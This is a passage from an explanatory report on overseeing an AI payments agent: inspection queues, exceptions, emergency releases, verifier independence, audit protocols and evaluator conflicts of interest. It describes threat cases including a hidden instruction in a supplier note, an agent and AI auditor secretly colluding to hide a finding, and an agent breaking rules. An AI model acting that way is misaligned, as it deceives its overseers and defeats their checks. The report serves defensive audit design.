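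When an action has several problems, *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) puts refusal first, then escalation to somebody with more authority, then waiting. It allows an action only if every applicable check passes. Under that order, a payment for the wrong amount that also lacks a goods receipt is refused immediately, without anyone having to chase the warehouse for the receipt.

### When nobody answers

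None of the four designs described here treats a missed review deadline as approval. Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, proposes rules for when an agent may act. If a required review is late, the agent must defer or stop, and the software may never approve the action automatically. Besanson's design denies the action if no reviewer can decide in time. AWS suggests trying a second reviewer or a manager, or falling back to a safe default, which usually means blocking the action. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), the system makes a new decision at the deadline, often to pause or escalate.

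*Right to History* (2026) treats a timeout as a rejection. This is safe for the payment, but the company should still record expired inspections separately from failed ones. After a failed inspection, somebody has to investigate the payment, while after an expired one, somebody has to find out why nobody looked at it. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) requires the system to store whether facts were missing or a violation was confirmed, much like He and Yu's distinction between unknown and violated conditions.

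When an approval arrives, it must still pass the gateway's last-moment recheck. *Faramesh* (2026), a proposed control layer for agents, and *Right to History* both evaluate an action again after a person approves it.

Denial on timeout works only for an action that is still on hold. If the money has already left, the company has to alert the controller, open a new inspection and hold further payments to that supplier.

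The list of pending inspections also has to remain available after the agent's session ends. AWS warns that its agent runtime ends a session after 15 minutes if waiting for a reviewer blocks the regular health check. The company could lose track of a held payment recorded only in that session, so it keeps the list in its accounts software.

Zabolotnii tested his rules on constructed cases and on 124 more that another vendor's model wrote blind. The rules let through 35 of the 79 faulty actions in those 124 cases because no check covered those faults. Similarly, a list of pending inspections can't show an inspection that the tier rules should have required but didn't.

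### Five kinds of exception

People may have good reasons to let a payment go through without its full inspection. Koch distinguishes five decisions that people tend to conflate in everyday speech. The definitions below are his, but the payments and the resulting inspection states are invented for the company.

| Decision | What it does | Payment example | Inspection state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiver | Suspends a criterion for a limited scope and time | The warehouse scanner breaks, so for one week the company pays three named suppliers up to 5,000 euros each without a goods receipt | Waived for that criterion; the others still need a pass |
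| Concession | Accepts a known fault in one case | An invoice for 12,600 euros is 600 over the order because freight costs rose, and the controller agrees to pay it | Failed |
| Dispensation | Changes when a duty falls due but keeps the duty | The company pays a builder 20,000 euros on Tuesday and inspects the roof on Thursday, when the scaffolding comes down | Required, with a new deadline |
| Acceptance of residual risk | Accepts the possible loss that remains | A 60,000-euro prepayment passes every check, but the company would lose it if the supplier went bankrupt | Passed |
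| Deferral | Leaves the matter open and gives no permission | Nobody can confirm a consultant's day rate until Monday, so a payment of 15,000 euros waits | Required |

These distinctions matter most when somebody treats a weak decision as a strong one. Koch's test plan includes a case in which a deferral or an acceptance of risk is used in place of a waiver. A button labelled "defer to Monday" that also takes the payment off hold would cause this fault unintentionally.

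When a release depends on an exception, Koch wants the gate to record the result as "waived" and never as a pass. He also rules out exceptions to four controls: identity, the integrity of the record, its link to the exact action, and the integrity of the gate. If the link to the exact action could be waived, someone could use the concession for the 12,600-euro invoice to release any payment.

*Implementing the Spec Growth Engine* (2026) describes a tool for agents that write software. Anyone, including the agent, may request a waiver, but only a person can grant one, with a named owner and an expiry date. An expired waiver blocks the work until somebody renews it or fixes the problem. This requirement came from an early run in which an agent broke the rules and explained why in prose that no check read.

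A waiver can also name later checks that will replace the suspended one, such as a stock count at the end of the week for the broken scanner. *Engineering as Code* (2026) proposes a waiver record that lists these checks, with the decision reopened if they fail. The prototype does not yet implement the full record and only lets a user skip a rule or turn it into a warning.

### Emergency releases

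On Tuesday evening, a cold-store operator refuses to hand over 200,000 euros' worth of frozen food until the company pays an overdue 30,000-euro bill. The food will spoil overnight, and the inspectors have gone home.

Lu's rule of stopping first and verifying afterwards covers shutdowns, which limit what an agent can do, so it doesn't justify this payment. Anyone in the finance department should be able to freeze the agent's payments without asking. But an emergency payment sends money out before a required check, and inventing an emergency is an obvious tactic for a fraudster, so the company needs strict limits on emergency payments.

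In the example company, only the financial controller or one named deputy may release an emergency payment, and neither may release one they requested. The payment can't exceed 50,000 euros, and it has to go to an account the company has paid before and nobody has edited in the past 90 days. Changes to bank details never qualify for emergency release. The fixed rules and the gateway's final recheck still run, because they take seconds. Each permission covers one payment and expires at midnight.

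In Koch's terms this is a dispensation, so the inspection is late but still due. Someone other than the person who released the money must finish it by noon on the next working day, or by the bank's deadline for recalling the transfer if that is earlier. While any such inspection is overdue, nobody can make another emergency release. Without this rule, a busy department might find the emergency route quicker than the ordinary one and start using it every week.

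### How a little more work makes a long queue

Suppose a vendor withdraws the model behind the company's AI verifier, and one person on the controller's team has to inspect all 200 high and critical actions each month. Over 20 working days, that averages ten a day. Each inspection takes 40 minutes on average, so the inspector can do 12 in an eight-hour day, two more than the daily average.

The simplest queue model, known as M/M/1, gives two averages. λ (lambda) is the number of inspections that arrive each day, and μ (mu) is the number the inspector can complete:

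average number pending = λ / (μ − λ)

average time to a result = 1 / (μ − λ).

If inspections arrive at a rate of λ = 10 per working day and can be completed at a rate of μ = 12, five are pending on average, including the one in progress, and each takes half a working day on average from request to result. If arrivals rise by 15% to 11.5 per day, the averages become 23 inspections and two working days. At 12 arrivals per day, the queue has no stable average and keeps growing.

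The backlog gets this bad because the inspector can't use quiet hours to do inspections that haven't arrived yet. At ten arrivals a day, the inspector is idle for a sixth of the time, which leaves time to catch up after a busy morning. At 11.5 arrivals, the idle time falls to a twenty-fourth, or 20 minutes a day.

The model assumes that requests arrive at random around a steady average, that inspection times vary widely (following an exponential distribution), and that one inspector takes requests in order. It also assumes that every request stays in the queue until it is finished and that the queue has had time to settle. At 11.5 arrivals a day, settling takes many months, so the company would see the number of pending inspections rise slowly long before the average reached 23. Invoices that arrive in batches at the end of the month would make the delays worse. More uniform inspection times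 would shorten the queue. If every inspection took exactly 40 minutes, an average of about three would be pending at ten arrivals a day, instead of five.

The average also hides how many inspections miss their deadline. In this model,

share that takes longer than t days = e^(−(μ − λ)t).

If inspections are due within one working day and overdue requests stay in the queue, 14% of inspections would be late when ten requests arrive a day, and 61% when 11.5 arrive.

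Besanson applies the multi-reviewer version of this model and compares the wait with the time in which somebody can still undo the action. If the wait is longer, human oversight is only nominal. In his worked example, the software holds purchase orders of 50,000 euros or more and denies any still pending after 600 seconds. With inspections that average 40 minutes, nearly 80% of orders would time out even if the inspector started on each one immediately, so the company needs a much longer limit or much shorter inspections.

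### More inspectors, better rules or fewer actions

The table starts from 11.5 arrivals a day and changes one thing at a time. The size of each improvement is assumed.

| Remedy | Arrivals a day | Capacity a day | Average number pending | Average time, in working days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5 | 12 | 23 | 2 |
| Fixed rules reject two faulty requests a day before the inspector sees them | 9.5 | 12 | 3.8 | 0.4 |
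| Software collects the documents in advance, which saves about six minutes an inspection | 11.5 | 14 | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| The agent combines invoices from one supplier into fewer payments | 10 | 12 | 5 | 0.5 |
| A second inspector | 11.5 | 24 | 1.2 | 0.1 |

A second inspector shortens the queue most but costs a salary, and both inspectors would be idle about half the time. Better rules are the obvious first step because they remove work that never needed a person.

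Telling the inspector to work faster is less promising. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a team that reviews AI work and also has to repair the errors it misses. Suppose the inspector speeds up to 13 inspections a day, but one payment in 20 comes back as a dispute that takes as long as three inspections. The disputes add about 1.7 inspections' worth of work a day, which brings the total to 13.2. That is more than the inspector can handle, so the queue grows without limit.

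The company could also stop the agent from submitting more than ten actions a day for inspection. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) shows that such a cap limits the reviewer's workload but doesn't guarantee a bounded backlog. If suppliers still send enough invoices for 11.5 inspections a day, 30 actions will be waiting outside the queue after 20 working days. The inspector's list won't show this backlog, and suppliers will wait just as long as they would without the cap. Combining invoices works better because it reduces the number of payments that need inspecting.

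Besanson's remedies include adding reviewers, blocking the whole type of action, and denying by default. He also suggests tightening the trigger so that requests reach people earlier, but he says this produces more requests and a longer wait.

The remedy to be wary of is moving payments to a lower tier. Suppose the company raises the start of the high tier from 10,000 to 20,000 euros, and this removes 4.5 inspections a day. The average number pending falls from 23 to 1.4, almost as low as with a second inspector, and without the expense. But the payments between 10,000 and 20,000 euros are as risky as before, and they now get only the medium tier's check, which may be done by a model from the same family as the agent.

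AWS recommends watching the review process for signs of fatigue or inefficiency and adjusting the tier thresholds accordingly. That makes sense if inspection results support the change, but a long queue is not evidence about risk. Even 300 consecutive inspections without an error would suggest only that fewer than about 1% of such payments are wrong.

In this company, the controller's team owns both the tier rules and the queue, so it will be tempted to shorten the queue by moving actions to a lower tier. Criterion I of the nuclear rules deals with the same conflict by having quality staff report to a level of management that gives them enough independence from cost and schedule. Somebody outside the controller's team should approve any change that moves actions to a lower tier, and the change should apply only to new requests so that it can't clear the existing backlog.

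### The register of pending inspections

A register lists every pending inspection with its owner, its deadline, the exposure (the most the company could lose if the action is wrong) and the reason for any delay. This invented one shows the position at 10:00 on Wednesday, 7 October 2026:

| Action | Action status | Inspection state | Owner | Deadline | Exposure in euros | Reason for delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
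| Pay a stationer 640 euros (monthly sample) | Carried out 1 October | Required; the first inspection expired on 6 October | Controller | 7 October, 17:00 | 640 | Ledger connector was down |
| Pay the cold-store operator 30,000 euros | Carried out 6 October, emergency release | Assigned | Inspector A | 7 October, 12:00 | 30,000 | Contract copy missing |
| Pay a builder 48,000 euros | Held | In progress | Inspector B | 7 October, 16:00 | 48,000 | Site manager has not confirmed the work |
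| Change a supplier's bank account | Held | In progress | Inspector A | 8 October, 12:00 | 60,000 | Second contact is away until tomorrow |
| Pay a software vendor 22,500 euros | Held | Required | Team leader, until assigned | 8 October, 17:00 | 22,500 | Waiting for an inspector |

Every row has an owner, including the two that no inspector has taken, but naming an owner isn't enough. Zabolotnii counts a review as available only if a qualified person can finish it by the deadline, given the length of the queue. If Inspector A already has two days of work ahead of an inspection that expires tomorrow, the software should warn the team leader today.

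Inspectors may want to take the largest exposures first. In the simple queue model, this makes small payments wait longer but leaves the average time unchanged, as long as large payments don't take longer to inspect. The 640-euro payment also matters more than its amount suggests because, in a monthly sample of 300 out of 19,000, it represents about 62 others that nobody will check.

The controller's team should report four figures each month to somebody outside the team:

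- **Oldest item.** The stationer's payment has waited four working days since the inspection first became necessary. This figure exposes a hard case that inspectors keep passing over for easier ones.
- **Value at risk.** The two payments already carried out come to 30,640 euros. The 130,500 euros in held actions belongs in a separate total, because the company still controls that money.
- **Share expired.** If 6 of September's 200 high and critical inspections expired, the share is 3%. Longer deadlines and more waivers would both lower it, so the report should list those as well.
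- **Actions completed before inspection.** There are two here, one from the low-tier sample and one emergency release.

The last figure should be zero, excluding low-tier actions and releases under a recorded exception. Any other case means the gateway sent a payment it should have held. Criterion XVI of the nuclear rules requires a plant to find the cause of a significant fault and prevent a repeat. The company should do the same before it lets the agent make another high-tier payment.

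## Testing whether the separation is real

The accounts-payable company now has an AI verifier (V2) for high-tier payments, two callers for bank-detail changes, signed records and a register of pending inspections. Its own staff set all of this up, so an outside assessor checks once a year whether it works as described. Written descriptions are a poor guide to whether such controls work. *When Agents Act Unwatched* examined 63 public descriptions of agent systems. Of these, 40 clearly showed how the agent used its tools and 37 how it logged its steps, but only 6 clearly showed where somebody could stop an action and only 2 how to recover from a wrong one.

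The assessor works through the steps below in order because each one affects how to interpret the next. For example, a signature on a record means little until the assessor knows what else the signer's account can do. This suggested order draws on the proposals for agents and on ordinary audit practice, and is not a standard.

### Listing what each side runs on

The assessor first checks the lineages of the agent and V2 as they are running that day. Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest comparing the company's inventory with the system that issues accounts, the store that holds passwords and keys, and the gateway's configuration. Bills also help, because model vendors usually itemise charges by model.

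A list can miss a shared component that goes by two names. The assessor can find some of these by switching off the agent's components in a test copy of the system. For example, V2 might still read the ledger when the agent's connector is down, as it should, but lose the text of scanned invoices when the agent's document reader is down. That would mean V2 and the agent share the reader, even if the diagram shows them as separate. If the reader drops the minus sign on a credit note, both will mistake the credit note for another invoice.

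This step is complete when every entry either comes from the running system or is marked as based only on the vendor's word. It fails if the assessor finds a shared component that nobody declared. An entry that nobody can fill in counts as shared.

### Mapping control and money

The assessor then finds out who deploys, pays for, hosts and can instruct each side. Ghanem and Al-Bander call the result a principal graph and would check it against contracts, payment records and conflict-of-interest declarations. Inside a company, the assessor also needs the reporting lines and the terms of people's bonuses.

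Separation usually fails because one person is connected to both sides. The company accepted a common employer for both sides when it settled for an in-house team, but it did not accept that the financial controller, whose team runs V2, should earn a bonus for paying suppliers early. With that bonus, the controller would lose money whenever V2 held a payment, and the controller can overrule V2. This conflict would appear in the bonus letter but not in an organisation chart.

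### Trying the forbidden actions

The accounts software can list what each account may do, which shows what the company intended. The assessor then tries actions that should be impossible, on harmless targets and with written permission. Using the agent's credentials, the assessor tries to pause V2, edit its criteria, change a number in the protected phone directory, sign with V2's key and alter an old record. Using V2's credentials, the assessor tries to send a payment and edit a supplier's record.

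The separation passes each test if the agent's attempt is refused and the refusal is logged. A refusal that isn't logged still counts as a failure, though a lesser one, since nobody would notice if the agent kept trying.

Indirect routes need more thought, because the agent may be unable to edit V2's criteria but able to edit the folder from which V2 loads them, or to reset the password of someone who can. The assessor also needs to see V2 stop an action. As *When Agents Act Unwatched* points out, a validator can have access to the final result and still lack the authority to block its release. Submitting one faulty payment is enough to find out whether the gateway holds payments that V2 fails.

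Suppose that in this company every direct attempt fails, as it should, but the assessor finds one administrator account that can run V2, sign its records, and also edit the agent's settings.

### Matching 200 effects to their records

Next, the assessor starts from what happened and looks for the matching records, because a search that starts from the records can't find an action that has none. The assessor takes September's payments from the bank's statement and the bank-detail changes from the database's change history, neither of which the agent can edit. The assessor sets aside payments that staff made under their own names and sorts the rest into tiers by amount and account, without relying on the labels in the accounts software. This gives 200 effects in the high and critical tiers.

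Each high-risk or critical action should have a verification record with the digest of that exact action, a pass that was still valid when the action took effect, and a signature from an identity that was allowed to sign.

| September's high and critical effects | Number | Share of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Shown by the bank and the change history | 200 | 100% |
| With a matching verification record | 197 | 98.5% |
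| With a record signed by the administrator account | 9 | 4.5% |
| Met the requirement | 188 | 94% |

The company might have reported 100% for September, since all 197 records show a pass. That figure would have been accurate for the records but would have omitted the three actions that matter most, which the gateway released without a pass. The assessor has to find out how that happened. Perhaps a second route to the bank bypasses the gateway, in which case the number of such actions could be much larger next month.

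V2 may have checked the payments in the nine records properly, but whoever used the administrator account could have changed what the agent did and then signed for the result, much as Leeson could both trade and settle. On Koch's scale these checks reach I2 at most, and the high tier requires I3. The company should repeat them under V2's own identity and remove the administrator account's power either to change the agent's actions or to sign for the results. Clean results would be reassuring about the payments but would not change the September figure of 188.

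None of this means that 12 payments were wrong or that 188 were right. It measures only whether the required check took place.

The assessor also matches records back to payments. Some records will have no matching payment because V2 blocked the payment or somebody cancelled it. A record that matches two payments is a failure, because it means the gateway accepted the same approval twice.

A final useful test is to follow two or three actions from start to finish. *When Agents Act Unwatched* divides an action's path into permission, action, trace, checkpoint, validation, recovery and contestation, and treats a missing connection between any of them as a break. A held payment might have flawless records up to validation, yet the supplier waiting for the money can't contest the hold because they have no reference number and no one to call.

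### Seeding 60 known faults

A verifier that passes everything could still produce complete records. To test V2, the assessor plants faulty payments among the real ones. Someone outside the controller's team keeps the list of planted payments. Each goes to an account the company owns, so the company loses no money if V2 passes one.

Suppose V2 catches all 60. If it really missed a share m of such faults, its chance of a perfect score would be

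chance of catching all 60 = (1 − m)⁶⁰.

The chance that V2 catches all 60 faults falls to 5% when its true miss rate, m, is 4.87%. At 95% confidence, V2 could therefore have a perfect score and still miss up to about 4.9% of faults. One miss in 60 would raise this upper limit to about 7.7%. V2 would have to catch 299 faults out of 299 to bring the limit below 1%.

The limit applies only to faults like the seeded ones, so a test with sixty overlooked credit notes doesn't measure how often the verifier misses forged letters. If the assessor plants ten faults of each of six kinds, a verifier that catches all sixty could still miss up to 26% of the faults of any one kind. The formula also assumes that each fault is a separate trial. Sixty copies of one faulty invoice with different supplier names are closer to one trial than to sixty. He and Yu's simulation had this weakness.

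The assessor can use the earlier steps to choose which faults to plant. Since the agent and V2 turned out to share a document reader, some faults should be scans that this reader is likely to garble. Others should copy trouble that agents and fraudsters have already caused, such as an account number that changes after approval, a large payment split into five, or a supplier's note containing text addressed to an AI model. For bank-detail changes, the assessor can send a forged letter in the name of a real supplier who has agreed to it, and see whether both callers ring.

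Seeded faults lose their value as a test once the people who configure V2 have seen them. For agents that write software, Sion and April define an evaluation gap as the share of programs that pass the visible tests minus the share that pass hidden tests of the same specification. The same gap can be calculated for a verifier. If V2 caught all 30 faults left over from last year's assessment but only 24 of 30 new ones, the gap would be 20 percentage points, and the company should use the result on the new faults, 80%, as its estimate of V2's detection rate.

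### Reporting false alarms beside catches

A program that rejects every payment would also catch all 60 faults, so the assessor plants clean payments too and reports how many V2 wrongly held. Ghanem and Al-Bander want neither figure published without the other.

Suppose V2 holds 6 of 60 clean payments, or 10%. If 2 of a month's 200 high and critical actions are wrong, V2 would hold those 2 and about 20 good ones, so only about one hold in eleven would stop a faulty action. Reviewers who keep finding nothing wrong will probably check held actions less carefully before releasing them, so frequent false alarms can let faults through.

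No false alarms among 60 clean payments would be a good result, but by the same arithmetic, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 4.9%, or about ten needless holds a month.

Ghanem and Al-Bander cite one published test with this design, from the verification company whose register of web addresses included the cut-off pages. The test included 2,940 evaluations on 60 cases, reported results separately for four kinds of fault, and had no false alarms on 60 clean cases. Outsiders can rerun a sample of the checks. The test did not involve agents or hidden instructions, so it is more useful as a model for reporting results than as evidence about verifiers like V2.

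### Measuring the misses they share

The agent did not make the seeded faults, so V2 could catch every one and still miss the agent's own mistakes.

To measure this, the assessor has the agent process perhaps 400 realistic invoices with known correct answers, working alone. Suppose it gets 40 wrong. V2 then checks those 40 proposed payments and passes 14, so it misses 35% of the agent's errors, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 21% to 52%. A company that had seen only V2's perfect score on seeded faults would have expected a far lower miss rate.

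The company cannot get this figure from its ordinary logs, because a wrong payment that both the agent and the verifier passed looks the same there as a correct one. Somebody has to know the right answer from another source. Ghanem and Al-Bander take this point from Taiko Toeda and ask for a separate estimate, with an interval, for each pair of agent and verifier.

The company can't tell from a 35% rate whether the cause is a shared component or hard invoices, but it can run a second candidate verifier on the same 40 errors to help decide which one to use. If the second verifier passes only 4, the company has a good reason to prefer it, provided that it doesn't also hold far more good payments. With only 40 cases, though, a difference of one or two is meaningless.

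### The seven-step protocol

Ghanem and Al-Bander propose a seven-step protocol for whole audits that covers much of the same material. Each step produces an output that a third party can check.

| Step | What the auditor records | How a third party can check it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Inventory | The agent's identities, tools, credentials, memory and the systems it acts on | Compare with the account system, key store and gateway |
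| 2. Principal graph | Who deploys, pays for, hosts and can instruct each party | Read contracts, payment records and declarations of interest |
| 3. Lineage | The models, tools, guardrails and hosts in force at run time | Get identifiers from the running system |
| 4. Evidence | Where each record came from, whether the reading finished, and what it left out | Grade a sample of records again |
| 5. Probing | Results of tests with harmful requests, injected instructions and other scenarios | Repeat a sample of the tests |
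| 6. Determination | An opinion signed by a named person who has the authority to withhold it | Confirm that authority, and that no AI issued the opinion |
| 7. Report | The opinion, the three grades, the tier's minimum, the share of records with a stated scope, and any measured detection and false-alarm rates | Trace each conclusion to the records |

An auditor who uses AI must also apply the first four steps to that AI. In step 5, the tests must come from components at least one grade away from the agent's, because a test-writing model from the agent's own family may fail to generate the inputs that defeat it.

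For the accounts-payable company, the protocol has one gap, which is that it grades the records supporting the opinion and so can't grade a payment that has no record. In step 4, the auditor identifies the population the records came from, but an auditor who takes that population from the company's own log will count 197 actions and miss the other three.

The protocol condenses its result into grades. Sion and April avoid a single score because they see no empirical basis for combining different kinds of evidence into one number. Their report gives each requirement a status (verified, partially verified, violated or not verified) and lists what nobody tested. Ghanem and Al-Bander partly agree, since they require the three separate grades and treat the overall grade only as a summary. For a finance director, counts are more useful than grades or statuses, for example "188 of 200 checked as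 required, 60 of 60 seeded faults caught, 14 of 40 agent errors missed".

### What the model predicts for four arrangements

Ghanem and Al-Bander use their model to estimate how much various audits would find. They chose its parameters themselves, and nobody has measured any of the results on a deployed agent.

The model covers four kinds of fault involving an invented procurement agent. In the first, a hidden instruction in a supplier's note makes the agent suppress a warning. In the second, a duplicate invoice arrives with altered payee details. In the third, an operator rewrites the exception log. In the fourth, the agent and an AI auditor secretly coordinate to hide a finding. Each figure is the chance that the audit finds and reports a fault the agent missed.

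| Arrangement | P, S, E | Hidden instruction | Duplicate invoice | Rewritten log | Secret coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team, agent's model family, provider's logs | 1, 0, 1 | 5.9% | 5.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Outside firm, agent's model family, witnessed logs | 2, 0, 2 | 8.9% | 8.9% | 90.0% | 8.9% |
| Auditor appointed by a regulator, separate components, provider's logs | 3, 3, 1 | 85.9% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
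| Outside firm, separate components, attested records | 2, 3, 3 | 77.3% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 77.3% |

The 5.9% is the product of two assumed rates: a second agent from the same family catches about 9.9% of what the first missed, and an internal team reports 60% of what it catches. Other plausible rates give results from 2.0% to 15.7%. The zeros do not depend on these rates, because the model assumes that a rewritten log and secret coordination leave no trace in ordinary provider logs, so even a better auditor could not detect them from those logs.

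The 77.3% in the last row relies on the optimistic figure for fully separate components. Ghanem and Al-Bander also give a more cautious reading, in which these components do no better on the hardest faults than an ordinary model from another vendor. The worst case then falls to 45.8%. That is still well above zero, so a gap between the first and last rows remains, but its size depends mostly on assumptions.

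The comparison between the first two rows is the most useful for a company with a limited budget. Under these assumptions, hiring an outside firm does little against three of the four faults if the firm uses the same model family as the agent. An assessor can establish which model family the firm uses in the first step, before anyone signs a contract.

The model also doesn't count faults that human auditors find for themselves, so 5.9% is not an estimate for a team that phones suppliers and reads invoices. It also omits records that the provider invents before any witness has seen them. When Ghanem and Al-Bander add that fault, the worst case drops to zero for every arrangement with an evidence grade below 3, which includes all of this company's tiers.

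### Who may assess

Anyone who built or runs the arrangement is poorly placed to assess it. The verification company with the register gave itself a 2 for control and a 2 for evidence. Ghanem and Al-Bander note that a company grading itself is in the position of grade 0, whatever grade it gives itself.

A certificate doesn't establish that a verifier is separate from the agent either. Ghanem and Al-Bander read ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for bodies that certify how organisations govern their AI, as covering the certifier's impartiality, but not whether the certifier's own AI tools run on the same model as the audited system or whether anyone could have altered the records. A company could hold a certificate from an impartial body while its payment verifier missed a third of the agent's errors.

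The British government published its AI Risk Management Toolkit on 8 September 2026, for public bodies to assess the risks of their own AI projects. Ghanem and Al-Bander find that most of it needs no outside audit, but that several of its recommended measures depend on independence without specifying how much:

- External experts should test the system's accuracy and performance, and they have to be independent of the AI project team. The toolkit does not address which models or tools they use.
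- Separate teams should carry out evaluations, to counter groupthink. Testers who use a model from the same family may bring back the same blind spots.
- Teams should keep logs and preserve material for legal review. They don't have to make tampering detectable.
- Teams may estimate the likelihood of a risk partly by using a model, which could be a relative of the one under assessment.

A team could therefore record these measures as done and lower its risk score, even though the testers used the agent's own model family and the operator could still rewrite the logs. To prevent this, Ghanem and Al-Bander propose writing the three grades beside each measure, which takes almost no effort.

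Large accounting firms are used to independence rules about people and money, but their tools need examining too. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a 2025 review in which the Financial Reporting Council, the British audit regulator, found that the country's six largest accounting firms did not formally monitor how their automated tools affected audit quality. Before hiring any assessor, the company should ask for the lineage of the assessor's AI tools.

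### Accenture as Anthropic's evaluator

A dispute among AI companies shows how an assessor's other business can affect its financial independence. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, pledged to have outside evaluators work inside the company. Six days later, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) named the consulting firm Accenture for this role. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is to test models and their safeguards, with access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years.

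Accenture also earns money from Anthropic's products. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group, with training on its Claude models for about 30,000 Accenture staff. On its website, Accenture offers clients "a ready-made bench of Claude experts" and promotes a security platform it launched with Anthropic.

On the day Anthropic named Accenture, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations called for stricter conditions in an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to have no "other significant commercial business" with the AI companies they examine, no AI company to own or govern an evaluator, and no payment to depend on the findings. The letter does not name Accenture, but Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* connects the condition on other business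 to the joint business group, since a damning report on Claude could hurt Accenture's own sales.

Anthropic argues that Accenture will bring to the evaluation a practical understanding of how businesses and governments use AI, gained from working with them. Anthropic points out that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluators, and accepts that it remains responsible for its models' safety. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic is paying Accenture directly because the work is urgent, but thinks pooled or government money should fund it in the long term. The arrangement is not exclusive. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* quotes Anthropic's plan to add other evaluators, while Accenture does similar work for other developers.

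These are reasonable arguments for Accenture's competence and for starting soon. Having more evaluators would also make it harder for one firm's oversight to go unnoticed. But none of this removes the business tie, which is what the signatories' condition is about. The two sides disagree less about direct payment than it might seem, because the letter rules out only payment that depends on the findings.

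The critics have faced similar questions about their own independence. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) describes the Forum's members as closely tied to the AI industry through donors and people who move between the two. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises the Forum's own standard, AEF-1, arguing that its employment check misses recent jobs and pending job offers, and that the standard cannot deal with an evaluator who goes easy on a company in the hope of being invited back. Others have questioned the independence of METR, one of the best-known evaluators, because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives.

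Control over the report can matter as much as money. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, which carries Reuters' reporting from October 2026, describes negotiations over what evaluators may publish. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before control their conclusions and what they publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI signed up four assessors in November. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can in many cases approve the assessors' team members and choose which staff they talk to. (The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI.) thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes a useful protection that one of the four, Apollo Research, obtained. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not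 simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

The accounts-payable company faces a smaller version of the same choice. Suppose one candidate would charge 40,000 euros for the yearly assessment and already earns 600,000 a year from maintaining the agent. An unfavourable report would put at risk income worth 15 times the assessment fee. This firm would still score 2 for control on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale, the same as a firm with no other business there, because the scale covers who hires and pays the assessor but not what else the assessor sells.

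The company should therefore ask each candidate assessor for its total income from the company and from the agent's vendor over the past two years, along with any contracts it is bidding for. The assessment contract should set a fee that doesn't depend on the findings, let the assessor report directly to the board, and give nobody in the finance department the right to approve the report's text. If the company removes confidential details, the assessor should be free to describe the effect of removing them.

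### When to test again

An assessment applies only to the system as it ran when the assessor examined it, so a later change can make the result out of date. Ghanem and Al-Bander set no timetable for retests, but the company can work one out from the steps each change affects.

| Change | Example | Steps to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model version on either side | Vendor B replaces the model behind V2 | Lineage, seeded faults, clean payments and shared misses |
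| Newly shared tool | The IT department moves the agent and V2 to one connector | Lineage, faults aimed at that tool, and shared misses |
| Changed permission | An administrator gains access to V2's signing key | Permissions, and the matching of effects to records |
| Reorganisation | Accounts payable moves into the financial controller's team | The map of control and money, and permissions |

A vendor may change a model without announcing it or changing its name, so the company should also run a small set of seeded and clean payments through V2 every week. A sudden change in the results is a reason to repeat the full tests, even if nobody knows of a new version. Until V2 passes them, a member of the controller's team can check the high-tier payments by hand.

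The assessor has to check when a permission was in force, as well as whether it is in force now. If an administrator could use V2's key from Friday to Monday, the assessor has to examine every record signed on those days, even if the company withdrew the access on Monday morning.
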